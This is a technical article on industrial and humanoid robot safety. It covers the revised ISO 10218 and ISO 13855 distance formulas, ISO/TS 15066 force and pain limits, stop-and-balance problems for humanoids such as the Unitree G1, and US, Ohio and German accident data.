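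The revision also adds functions that limit a robot's stopping time and stopping distance. Without them, integrators have to rely on the manufacturer's measurements, taken at 33, 66 and 100 percent of the maximum speed, load and extension. A robot with these functions has to move slowly enough to stop within the set limits. With a stopping distance limit of 30 centimeters, a reaction time of 20 milliseconds and braking at 5 m/s², it could move at up to 1.6 meters per second. If a heavy load halved the braking rate, it would have to stay below 1.2 meters per second. Hartmann and colleagues note that Part 1 no longer requires the stopping measurements for robots that have these functions.

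Part 1 also now has separate clauses for mechanical, electromechanical, software-based and dynamic limits on motion. Dynamic limits can change while the robot works. Both parts cover the protection of safety settings, including checksums. The integrator's handbook must list each safety function with its level, inputs, outputs, response time and settings, so a later owner can check the numbers the integrator used. A statement of "PL d" alone would not allow this.

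The standard is voluntary, but since the EU harmonized both parts under the Machinery Directive on September 7, 2026, a manufacturer that follows them can presume that its product meets the directive's requirements. According to ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), the Slovak edition of Part 2, this presumption applies only to the clauses listed for the purpose in the standard, and only within the standard's scope. The scope excludes places open to the public and the hazards that arise when a robot is mounted on a mobile platform.

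The US national robot safety standard, R15.06, follows ISO 10218, and its 2025 edition adopts the revised text. Certificates take longer to change, so a buyer has to check which edition a robot's certificate covers. ABB's June 2025 SafeMove manual, for example, still refers to the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1.

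## Distance and contact-force limits for robots that share space with people

Most of the limits described so far depend only on the machine, so the safety part can check them with sensors on the motors. Those limits aren't enough for a robot arm that works across a bench from a person with no fence between them. An arm moving at 1 meter per second may be harmless when the person is 3 meters away but dangerous when the person's hand is on the bench.

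Integrators have two main ways to protect a person who shares space with a robot arm. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the arm according to its distance from the person. Power and force limiting allows the arm to touch the person but limits how hard. ISO set out the details of both methods in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated most of the specification and made the distance formula binding.

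### The distance formula in ISO 13855

The simplest arrangement is a detection zone of fixed size around the robot. A laser scanner or camera watches the zone, and the robot stops when someone enters it. The edge of the zone has to be far enough away that the robot comes to rest before the person reaches it. ISO 13855 gives this distance as

S = K × T + C

- K is the speed at which the person approaches, 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm.
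- T is the total time from detection to standstill, including the sensor, the safety part and the robot's braking. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, anyone who measures T has to use the highest of 10 measurements.
- C is how far a part of the body can get past the edge of the zone before the sensor detects it.

The 2024 edition replaces C with a reaching distance and a supplement for factors such as measurement errors. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) works through an example in which a camera system above a robot monitors a cylindrical space. The robot stops in 0.3 seconds, and a walking person covers 480 mm in that time. The rest of the distance depends on the smallest object the camera system detects reliably.

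| Smallest detectable object | Reach before detection | Supplement for position error and object size | Total distance S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 388 mm (forearm and hand) | 105 mm | 973 mm |
| 70 mm | 850 mm (whole arm) | 120 mm | 1,450 mm |
| 200 mm | 850 mm (whole arm) | 250 mm | 1,580 mm |

Improving the sensor's resolution from 70 to 55 mm shortens the required separation distance by almost half a meter, because the sensor then detects the arm from the elbow upward. To get the same reduction by stopping faster, the robot would have to stop almost instantly.

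The formula assumes that the person enters through the zone, but a camera's zone can't extend to the floor without the floor triggering it. DGUV describes a test in which 43 schoolchildren aged 14 or older tried to crawl underneath. With a gap of 300 mm, 41 succeeded, but with 200 mm only one did. The old edition of ISO 13855 allowed a gap of 300 mm, but the new one limits it to 200 mm unless the risk assessment shows that 300 mm is acceptable.

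### Speed and separation monitoring

A fixed zone stops the robot even if it is moving slowly or away from the person. Speed and separation monitoring instead makes the robot's permitted speed depend on the distance. In the version that *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes, the robot runs at full speed while the person is in a green area, slows down when the person enters a yellow one and stops when the person enters a red one. Finer versions keep recalculating the distance that the robot needs:

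S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is the distance the person covers while the system reacts and the robot brakes. If the sensor doesn't measure the person's speed, the calculation assumes 1.6 m/s toward the robot.
- S_r is the distance the robot moves before it starts to brake.
- S_s is the distance it moves while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, as in ISO 13855.
- Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot.

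For a worked example, the settings can come from Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, who tested a UR10e arm from the Danish manufacturer Universal Robots. The system reacts in 0.15 seconds, the arm brakes at 2.5 m/s², and a single allowance of 0.25 meters covers intrusion and uncertainty. If the arm moves toward the person at 1 m/s, it needs 0.4 seconds to brake, so

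S_p = 1.6 × 0.55 + 1 × 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 1.48 meters

The person's own walking accounts for 0.88 meters of this. Solving the formula for the robot's speed gives the highest speed allowed at each distance:

| Distance to the person | Highest speed toward the person |
|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.41 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.02 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.56 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0.31 m/s |
| 0.49 m or less | 0 |

Optimistic inputs can make the required distance look much shorter. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates only 0.236 meters, before the sensor terms, for a UR10e moving at 5 m/s. The calculation assumes that the arm stops in 100 milliseconds and travels 0.05 meters while braking. But an arm that slows evenly from 5 m/s to rest in that time travels 0.25 meters, which would raise the total to 0.436 meters. The calculation also assumes a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, which covers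 two cycles of the robot's control loop but not the extra time a camera system needs to find a person.

The assumed walking speed is another weak point. DGUV reports that a mixed-reality experiment with 20 people confirmed 1,600 mm/s for ordinary work. However, a person running at 3 m/s covers 1.65 meters in the 0.55 seconds that the arm in the worked example needs to stop, which is more than the entire 1.48-meter distance.

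Detecting a person is also harder than reading an encoder. A drive can detect most electrical encoder faults, but a camera system that overlooks someone may give the same output as it would for an empty room.

### From a permitted force to a permitted speed

In power and force limiting, the safety part limits the arm's speed and force so that a collision stays tolerable wherever the person is. This doesn't require a sensor that detects people. IBF Solutions distinguishes clamping, where, for example, a hand is stuck between the arm and a table, from free impact, where the arm pushes a body part that can move away.

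For free impacts, ISO/TS 15066 has a simple model that turns a permitted force into a permitted speed. The model treats the body part as a mass with a spring in front of it. When the arm hits, the spring compresses until it has absorbed the energy of the relative motion:

F² / (2k) = ½ × μ × v²

Here F is the highest permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and v is the speed of the arm relative to the person. The combined mass μ depends on the effective masses of the body part (m_h) and the robot (m_r):

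μ = 1 / (1/m_h + 1/m_r)

The permitted speed is therefore

v = F / √(μ × k)

Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 15 kilograms hits a hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimeter, and the permitted force for a brief impact is 280 newtons. With these illustrative values, the reduced mass of the arm and hand is 0.58 kilograms, and the arm may move at up to 1.35 m/s.

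Doubling the arm's mass lowers the permitted speed only to 1.33 m/s, because the light hand moves out of the way. The mass of the body part matters much more. The permitted speed falls to 0.31 m/s if the mass behind the contact is 40 kilograms instead of 0.6 and everything else stays the same.

Clamping is far worse. A hand against a table can't move away, so it has to absorb all the energy of the arm. If the permitted clamping force is 140 newtons, the same calculation gives

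v = 140 / √(15 × 75,000) = 0.13 m/s

This is a tenth of the speed for a free impact, and the motors must also stop pushing. An integrator can therefore run the arm much faster by removing places where it could trap a hand. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that integrators typically set one constant speed to suit the worst collision possible at a workplace. The arm then moves slowly even when nobody is near.

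### How much force hurts

The permitted forces and pressures are based on the onset of pain. ISO/TS 15066 lists limits for 29 points on the body, some of them based on experiments at the University of Mainz with 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) describes the method. A machine pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against the body with steadily increasing force, and the subject pushed a button when it began to hurt.

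DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* gives a median pain threshold of 58 newtons for the pad of the index finger, but the most sensitive tenth of the subjects felt pain at 35 newtons or less and the least sensitive tenth only at 102 or more. The median for the chewing muscle was 15 newtons. The researchers found 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements. DGUV considers the thresholds safe limits for clamping healthy people but warns against applying them to the sick.

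The Mainz experiments covered only slow pressure from a fairly narrow object. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens et al., 2022), the limits for impacts and for broad, blunt contact were estimates from the literature. To replace these estimates, Behrens and colleagues tested 112 people at 28 points on the body. A hand-cranked device clamped the body part, and a pendulum struck it at up to 1.25 m/s, a little faster each time, until the subject said "stop." The subjects wore sleep masks and headphones so that they wouldn't tense their muscles before each blow.

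Behrens and colleagues set their limits at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds because ISO/TS 15066 does so for clamping by narrow objects. A contact exactly at the limit would therefore cause slight pain in three-quarters of people. However, bruising or swelling begins at roughly three times the force that causes pain, and the researchers ask whether limits based on pain slow robots down too much.

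The data also have gaps. Physicians ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there could affect vital nerves, so Behrens and colleagues estimated its limit as 1.2 times that of the temple. They also found that women and men have different thresholds in some parts of the body, which makes studies of men alone a poor basis for general limits. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) tested 90 Korean men at 15 points on the body, and *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han and colleagues, 2022) tested 40 men at 29. In the 2022 study, pain began at 24 to 107 newtons on average, depending on the point, and became unbearable at 90 to 430.

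### Blunt tools, sharp tools and measurements on site

A force that is harmless from a padded surface can cut skin if it comes from a narrow edge, so ISO/TS 15066 limits both force and pressure. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, explain that the permitted force is the pressure limit multiplied by the contact area, up to the force limit.

Suppose the force limit is 140 newtons, the pressure limit is 200 newtons per square centimeter, and the arm hits a person's hand with 100 newtons. If a padded gripper touches the hand over 5 square centimeters, the average pressure is 20 newtons per square centimeter, and the arm meets both limits. If the corner of a tool touches only 0.2 square centimeters, the pressure rises to 500 newtons per square centimeter, and the arm would have to hit with no more than 40 newtons to meet the pressure limit. Slowing the arm down may not be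 enough, because ISO/TS 15066 doesn't allow sharp shapes on the robot's surface, according to Behrens and colleagues. Hartmann and colleagues list remedies that include rounded edges, larger contact surfaces and soft covers.

Because the same arm can pass with one tool and fail with another, the 2025 revision no longer uses the term "collaborative robot."

The relationship between contact area and pain may be more complicated than the two-limit model implies. Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, pressed square plungers with sides of 7, 14 and 24 mm against the arms and hands of 11 men. Just above the elbow, pain began at an average of 20 newtons with the smallest plunger, 64 with the medium one and 32 with the largest. The medium plunger needed the most force at all six points tested, whereas the model predicts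 that the largest needs at least as much. The researchers can't yet explain this. They tested few people and raised the force by hand, so the result justifies more tests but not new limits.

The revision requires integrators to measure force and pressure on the finished installation. They place an instrument where the arm could hit or trap someone and let the arm run into it. A spring and a layer of damping material in the instrument simulate the body part, while sensors record the force and pressure. The integrators then compare the readings with the limits for that body part.

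The result holds only for the chosen points and conditions. A test at chest height won't show whether the robot's elbow can trap a hand against a post. Hartmann and colleagues note that integrators choose the critical points from experience, and suggest that simulations could help find them. They also expect the cost of measuring to discourage some companies from using robots this way where they don't need to.

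### Control software tested on a UR10e arm

Both methods slow the robot, so researchers are developing control software that respects the same limits with fewer stops. In June 2026, Parma and colleagues compared two control methods of this kind with a standard monitoring baseline. The baseline keeps the arm on its planned path and slows it according to the formula behind the earlier table, with the person's approach speed always set to 1.6 m/s.

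The two new methods use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive as long as the system is within its limit. Here

h = d_min − C

where d_min is the shortest distance that the software predicts between the person and the arm if the arm began an emergency stop now. The prediction uses the person's measured speed and acceleration. Every 2 milliseconds, the software looks for the command that best serves the task while satisfying

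dh/dt + γ × h ≥ 0

The margin h may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero. The constant γ sets how fast the margin may shrink at a given size.

Method I lets the arm leave its path to avoid the person. Method II does too, but only within set bounds, and it can also slow the arm down. The researchers ran each controller in simulation for 15,000 seconds with the same recorded human movements, and tested the two new methods on a real arm.

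| | Baseline | Method I | Method II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed in simulation | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Planned points reached | 100% | 63% | 93% |
| Average speed relative to plan | 15% | Not applicable | 81% |
| Average path error in simulation | Not compared | 38 mm | 14 mm |
| Average path error on the real arm | Not compared | 23 mm | 11 mm |

Method II's path error was 63 percent lower than Method I's in simulation and about 51 percent lower on the real arm. The baseline can't leave its path, so Method II's advantage over it is speed, at about 19 seconds per lap compared with more than six minutes. Much of that gap probably comes from the baseline's pessimistic assumption about the person, and a monitor that measured the person's speed would do better.

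Parma and colleagues write that their approach mathematically guarantees safety, but the guarantee depends on correct predictions and on an arm that can brake at the rate used in the software's calculations. In the test on the real arm, the predicted distance sometimes fell below the minimum while the arm was still moving toward the person, because the person moved too fast for the arm to reverse in time. The researchers suggest using a larger minimum distance, which would reduce speed somewhat.

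In 0.0004 percent of its cycles, the software also failed to find a command in time and repeated the previous one. At 500 cycles per second, that happens about seven times an hour. Most of these lapses are probably harmless, but a function certified to PL d must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

Such software is therefore commanding software, even though its purpose is safety. A single Python program on a desktop processor calculated the commands, without the two channels and self-tests of a certified function. A separate certified monitor would still have to stop the arm if the software let it get too close to a person. If that monitor used the baseline's formula, it would intervene in many situations where Method II keeps the arm moving, and most of the gain would disappear. To keep the gain, the monitor would need its own reliable measurement of how people move.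 Parma and colleagues note that sensors certified to track people have begun to reach the market.

### Choosing tasks that avoid slowdowns

A company can also recover some of the lost time without changing the safety function. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò and colleagues, 2025) describes a UR5e, a smaller arm from the same manufacturer, putting items into four boxes while a person packed and inspected nearby. The arm slowed in steps as the person came within 1.6 meters.

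When the arm chose its next box at random, it ran at 60 percent of its normal speed on average and took 24.7 seconds per task. The researchers then trained a neural network on about 90 minutes of data to predict how much each choice would slow the arm. Choosing the box with the smallest predicted slowdown raised the average speed to 74 percent and cut the time by 25 percent, to 18.6 seconds. In a second version, full boxes stayed in place until all four were full, so the arm had fewer choices and the time fell by only 19 percent.

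Always choosing the box farthest from the person hardly helped, because the person had often moved by the time the arm got there. The network could predict these movements only because the work was repetitive and the person pressed a button at the start of each operation. Its predictions would probably be worse in less regular work. A wrong prediction would only slow the work, though, because the software chooses the box and doesn't control the speed limits.

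## Humanoid robots that fall when torque is removed

When an industrial robot arm loses torque, brakes on its joints usually hold it still. A spring-operated brake can also hold a hanging load without power. A two-legged robot that loses torque falls over, and locking its joints wouldn't prevent this, because a rigid body still topples if its weight isn't above its feet.

The fall is a hazard in itself. A rigid rod with a length L of 1.3 meters, about the height of the G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, tips over and reaches the floor with its top moving at

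v = √(3 × g × L) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.3) = 6.2 m/s

That is about 25 times the 250 mm/s limit for a robot arm under manual control. A real robot folds at the joints, which may reduce the force of the impact, but it can still hit anyone within about 1.3 meters.

### The fail-passive gap

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "fail-passive gap". Most machinery is fail-passive, meaning that it becomes safe when it loses power and stays safe without energy or computation. A humanoid's safe state is standing still in balance, which requires working sensors, software and motors. Certified equipment can deliver a stop request, but the robot has to keep balancing to carry it out, and nobody has established how often the balancing software fails.

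The researchers, who work for Siemens, built a conventional safety chain around a G1 to find exactly where certification breaks down. The robot carried a one-inch cube between two stations in a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 meters. A conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side. A stop goes as follows:

1. Someone breaks the light curtain or presses the emergency stop button.
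2. A safety controller reads the signal and decides to stop the robot.
3. The controller sends the request over a wireless network, using PROFIsafe to detect lost or corrupted messages.
4. A program on the robot's own computer receives the request and passes it to the balancing software.
5. The robot comes to a balanced standstill and stays there until an operator acknowledges the stop.

Certified products exist for the first three steps. The robot's computer is ordinary commercial hardware, so steps 4 and 5 have no safety rating. The robot could also stop for obstacles that its laser scanner detected, but the researchers left this function out of the safety case because they hadn't established its reliability.

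For comparison, they use a Siemens example of an emergency stop on an ordinary machine, in which two contactors cut the power.

| Part of the chain | PFH by ISO 13849-1 | PFH by IEC 62061 | Counterpart in the G1 cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Light curtain and emergency stop button |
| Safety controller with its inputs and outputs | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | Safety controller and its inputs |
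| Two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ | Wireless link, robot computer and balancing software, with no PFH |
| **Total** | **7.35 × 10⁻⁹** | **1.24 × 10⁻⁸** | **None** |

The first total corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years. If the G1 cell's first two parts were as good as those in the example, the whole chain would reach PL d, the usual grade for industrial robots, only if the rest of it failed dangerously no more than once in about 115 years.

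Testing alone could hardly prove such a rate. As a rule of thumb, T hours without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/T. Showing that it is below 10⁻⁶ per hour takes 3 million failure-free hours, which is 342 years of continuous operation for one robot or about four months for a thousand. A major change to the balancing software could require restarting the test.

The stop doesn't fit the rules for emergency stops either. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to category 1, but a robot that stays powered to hold its position looks more like category 2, which is not allowed for an emergency stop. They leave the classification open until someone has verified how the robot stops and whether it ever removes the power.

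### Twelve lost connections

The main test so far checked what the robot does when it loses contact with the safety controller. The researchers broke the connection in four ways, three times each: by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its cable and stopping the safety controller's processor. In all twelve trials the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and did not fall.

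These twelve trials are good evidence that the robot treats a lost connection as a stop request, but they are too few to show that falls are rare. If one stop in five ended in a fall, the robot would still complete twelve stops without falling about 7 percent of the time.

The test plan had eight scenarios, with 20 to 30 trials of each, or at least 10 if resources were short. In five of them, someone would break the light curtain or press the emergency stop while the robot was walking or handling the cube. Ding and colleagues report trial outcomes only for communication loss. They have not yet measured how often the system stops for no reason, how well it tolerates repeated restarts and lost data packets, or how stopping distance changes with walking speed. They also haven't calculated a PFH for the certified parts they installed.

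### Response time and the size of the cell

The required distance between the light curtain and the robot depends on how long a stop takes. The researchers' worst-case times for each stage add up as follows.

| Stage | With the measured wireless delay | With the watchdog limit |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | 11 ms | 11 ms |
| Input to the safety controller | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Safety controller | 40 ms | 40 ms |
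| Wireless transmission | 39 ms | 192 ms |
| Reception on the robot | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 1,000 ms | 1,000 ms |
| **Total** | **1,120 ms** | **1,273 ms** |
| **Distance walked at 1,600 mm/s** | **1.79 m** | **2.04 m** |

Ding and colleagues give a total of about 1.1 seconds, which matches the measured delay, but a safety distance should allow for the full watchdog time.

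Both distances are longer than the cell's 1.5-meter side, even before the usual allowance for a reaching arm. If a long side is open, no spot in the cell would be far enough from a curtain along that edge for the robot to stand. If a short side is open, the robot would have to stay within about a meter of the opposite end. To avoid these limits, the curtain has to be placed well outside the cell. The robot may also be walking toward the person, and at 0.5 m/s it could cover up to another 0.6 meters.

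Even 1,273 milliseconds may be too low, because the slowest communication-loss trial took 1.3 seconds, while the watchdog limit, reception and standstill add up to 1.21 seconds. Adding the 61 milliseconds for the curtain, input and controller to that trial's time gives 1.36 seconds, or 2.18 meters.

A faster network would barely help, because most of the total time is the robot stopping, which took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds in the researchers' measurements. If the robot could always stop in 0.3 seconds, the total with the measured wireless delay would fall to 0.42 seconds and the distance to 67 centimeters.

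### Why a harder stop can cause a fall

A robot arm on a solid base can brake as hard as its motors and gears allow. A humanoid can only push against the floor with its feet. If its center of mass is at height h, and its toes are a distance d in front of that point, the hardest it can brake without tipping over its toes is roughly

a = g × d / h

With h at 70 centimeters and d at 12, illustrative values for a small humanoid, this is 1.7 m/s². The limit also shrinks during the stop, because the body keeps moving forward over the feet. In this simplified model, the robot can stop without taking another step only if

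v × √(h / g) < d

which here means walking slower than 0.45 m/s. At 1 m/s it has to put a foot down 27 centimeters ahead of its center of mass. Engineers call this place the capture point.

If the stop request arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally can't freeze. It has to finish the step, put the foot in the right place and then settle. The stopping time therefore depends on when the request arrives, and Ding and colleagues say the separation distance has to allow for a request at the worst moment.

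A floor with more grip can make it harder for a humanoid robot to stop safely. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, simulated emergency stops of a G1 and found that it couldn't stop safely from 30.5 percent of states, which rose to 36.8 percent when they raised the friction. They explain that feet on a normal floor slip slightly and absorb some of the motion, while with more grip the same braking tips the robot over the edges of its feet.

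Until someone can quantify the balancing software's failure rate, Ding and colleagues recommend keeping the robot slow enough to recover its balance, limiting how often it has to stop, and physically protecting people in case it falls.

### Monitors that predict whether the robot can stop

A robot could try to avoid states that are bad for stopping. Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize such states in a task where a G1 carried objects from a conveyor cart to another place. They recorded the robot's state throughout the task, started simulations from many of those states, and triggered a stop in each. If the simulated robot fell or hit something before reaching a standing pose, they labeled the state unsafe. They then took more samples where the network made the most mistakes and trained it again. This gave about the same accuracy as sampling evenly, with 42 percent less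 data.

| Test | Unsafe states recognized | Safe states recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, after 17 rounds of extra sampling | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Separate simulation with a very cautious threshold | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Five new runs by the real robot | 94.1% | 70.0% |

On the real robot's runs, the monitor missed about one unsafe state in 17 and raised a false alarm in three out of ten safe ones. If every alarm stopped the robot, it would get little work done. The labels came from simulated stops, even for the real runs, so an error in the simulation could affect both the training and the test. In most of the unsafe states in this task, the robot's upper body would hit something during the stop, so the results are weaker evidence about balance than the percentages suggest.

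Sun and colleagues argue that recognizing more than 99 percent of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, but they confuse a percentage with an hourly failure rate. If a robot entered one unsafe state an hour and the monitor missed 0.6 percent of them, it would miss 6 × 10⁻³ per hour, about 6,000 times the SIL 2 limit. Not every miss would injure someone, but the accuracy figure can't show how many would. IEC 61508 has another scale, on which SIL 2 allows up to one failure in 100 demands, but it applies only to functions needed no more than once a year. Three of the Siemens researchers worked on both papers, and the later one says more cautiously that such a monitor can reduce the risk but doesn't by itself provide a failure rate for certification.

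Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, address what to do when the robot can't stop upright. They trained one network to stop a G1 and two more to predict whether the stop would succeed. If, at any of the last five time steps, either prediction indicated that the stop might fail, the robot switches to damping, in which the motors resist movement but don't hold the robot up, so it sinks to the floor.

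The stopping network succeeded in 96.4 percent of 179,650 simulated stops that began from recorded human movements it had not trained on. It did worse above 2 to 3 meters per second. In a separate simulation with movements like those in training, the full system made these decisions:

| Decision | Stop would have succeeded | Stop would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Try to stop upright | 13,873 | 31 |
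| Switch to damping | 1,491 | 766 |

The judges caught 96 percent of the stops that would have failed. But the robot would fall in 2,288 cases, nearly three times the 797 if it always tried to stop. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much gentler a damped fall is. Long and colleagues use a deliberately simple damped fall and consider a better one outside their scope.

They also triggered 150 stops on a real G1. The robot failed in 3 to 10 percent of attempts during the three easiest movements and in 93 percent (28 of 30) during the hardest. The logs did not include the robot's pose, so the researchers inferred falls from the judges' output, which makes the test a weak check on the judges.

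### The unfinished standard, ISO 25785-1

No published standard deals with this problem. In the original proposal for such a standard, ISO's experts explained that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, and that the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including those with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. ISO limits it to workplaces that bar or restrict public access, and plans a second part on integrating these robots into complete applications. The standard was a working draft in June 2025 and had reached committee draft by June 2026, so national standards bodies still had further drafts to review.

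Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a French news summary from September, reports that ISO had not announced a publication date. A guide for the trade magazine Robot Magazine had found that none of five ISO documents on humanoid and legged robots had been published. Manufacturers will therefore probably have to meet the EU's new Machinery Regulation from January 20, 2027 without a harmonized standard that fully covers a walking humanoid. The same robot may also need to meet different standards depending on whether it works on a production line or in a service role.

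A Chinese government draft from August calls for at least 100 humanoid robot standards by 2028, including some on safety, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

### How Agility Robotics changed its stop

In *Built for the Real World*, the American company Agility Robotics describes how it dealt with falls on its humanoid, Digit. The third-generation robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added an external safety controller, but Digit fell if there were communication problems. They later put a safety controller inside the robot and gave it a category 1 stop that also works without a connection. The motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

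Agility still considered this insufficient to protect people nearby and kept its deployed robots behind barriers. In September 2026 it unveiled a new model, Digit 5, which is supposed to work without barriers while keeping a safe distance from people. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how an onboard Nvidia computer detects people and the robot then moves away, stops or sits down. Neither account gives a failure rate for these reactions.

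Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, names Boston Dynamics and 1X as other companies with large advance orders for humanoids that will work alongside people. He expects the first robots to work outside safety cages within 18 months but considers the standards far from ready. He also warns that a polished demonstration shows only what a robot does under ideal conditions.

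### The case for sitting, kneeling or a wider base

If a robot can sit or kneel in a position that is stable without power, the safety part can remove torque once the robot is in that position. The final step can then be done by a contactor or Safe Torque Off, which makes the whole sequence a true category 1 stop. A sitting or kneeling robot also has less far to fall. If a 35-kilogram robot's center of mass would drop 60 centimeters in a fall from standing but only 30 from kneeling, kneeling halves the energy of the fall, from about 206 joules to 103.

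The robot still needs its balancing software while it sits down, but only for a few seconds. Suppose this software fails once in 1,000 hours, and the robot works near people for an eight-hour shift. If it stands the whole time, the chance of a fall is about 0.8 percent per shift. If it instead sits down and cuts its power whenever someone approaches, and does this 20 times a shift, taking 3 seconds each time, people are exposed to a possible fall for only one minute. The chance drops to 0.0017 percent per shift, or about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only twice the limit for PL d.

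Software that failed half as often would then be good enough, and about 6,000 failure-free hours could support that claim instead of 3 million. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the robot detects everyone in time and is no more likely to fall while sitting down than while standing. The robot would also have to spend those hours sitting down, in the conditions where it will work. A robot on a staircase or carrying a heavy box may be unable to sit down.

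A robot with a humanoid upper body on a wide, heavy wheeled base avoids the problem if it stays upright without power in every working position. It can't climb stairs and needs more floor space, but on a flat factory floor an ordinary Safe Torque Off could stop it without making it fall.

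## Recorded accidents, defects and intrusions

Walking humanoids are too new to have much of an accident record. Robot arms have been used in factories since the 1960s, and several countries have counted the deaths and injuries caused by these arms. The records describe what the person was doing better than the safety equipment, so they rarely show whether a safety function failed.

### Deaths and injuries in the United States

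*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) searched the federal census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 34 of them the robot was fixed in place, and in at least 32 of the 41 the robot hit or caught the person while moving under its own power.

At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance. The records describe the work in 17 of these cases, and 12 of them involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These jobs take people past the guards. The usual protection is lockout, in which workers switch off the power and put their own locks on the switch so nobody can turn it back on.

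The number of deaths hardly changed over the period, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000, so the risk per robot probably fell. Maintenance came up in 42 percent of the records in the first half of the period and 73 percent in the second, but the later records were also more detailed. A robot cell, cage or light curtain appears in only 10 of the 41 records.

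Injuries are more common than deaths. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) for 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and mostly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while 23 involved mobile robots and mostly caused leg and foot fractures. The researchers call for collision avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot, since a system that only recognizes whole people would fail to prevent many of these accidents.

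The largest and newest data set is in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), which identified 1,076 injury claims. About 85 percent were minor enough that the worker missed a week or less of work. Six claims for permanent total disability accounted for almost half of the $8.3 million total cost.

Many of the injuries had little to do with a moving robot. Overexertion, such as lifting parts, accounted for 21 percent, and falls, slips and trips for 11 percent. The researchers also tried to establish whether the robot had power and whether it was behind a cage:

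| | Yes | No | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot had power | 522 (49%) | 202 (19%) | 352 (33%) |
| Robot was in a cage | 150 (14%) | 336 (31%) | 590 (55%) |

Safe Torque Off (STO) couldn't have prevented the 202 injuries from robots that had no power. For more than half of the claims, nobody can tell whether there was a cage or, if there was, whether its door switch worked. The researchers class 76 percent of the claims as collaborative, but this category includes ordinary jobs such as welding and material handling. These robots can't all have been designed to touch people safely, because such arms were rare before the 2010s.

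Claims fell by 51 percent over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues plausibly suggest that newer safety standards may have helped. However, without reliable employee counts, they couldn't calculate injury rates, so some of the fall could be due to fewer people working at the insured companies.

### Accident rates and their limits

Universal Robots' *Improvements in Robot Application Safety* calculates an accident rate for Germany from accident insurers' counts and estimates of how many robots were in use. In 2018, robots were involved in 169 of 35,732 accidents with stationary machinery that kept someone off work for at least three days. In 2020, there was about one such robot accident for every 2,300 robots (0.00043 per robot), and the rate had been falling by 6 to 7 percent a year. The company sells robots and has an interest in the conclusion, but the accident counts come from the insurers.

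If each robot ran for 4,000 hours a year, the 2020 rate would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, close to the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. This similarity means little, because a safety function can fail while nobody is near the robot, and a person can be hurt while every safety function is working. The number of accidents per hour that someone spends within reach of a robot would be more useful, but none of these studies includes data on those hours.

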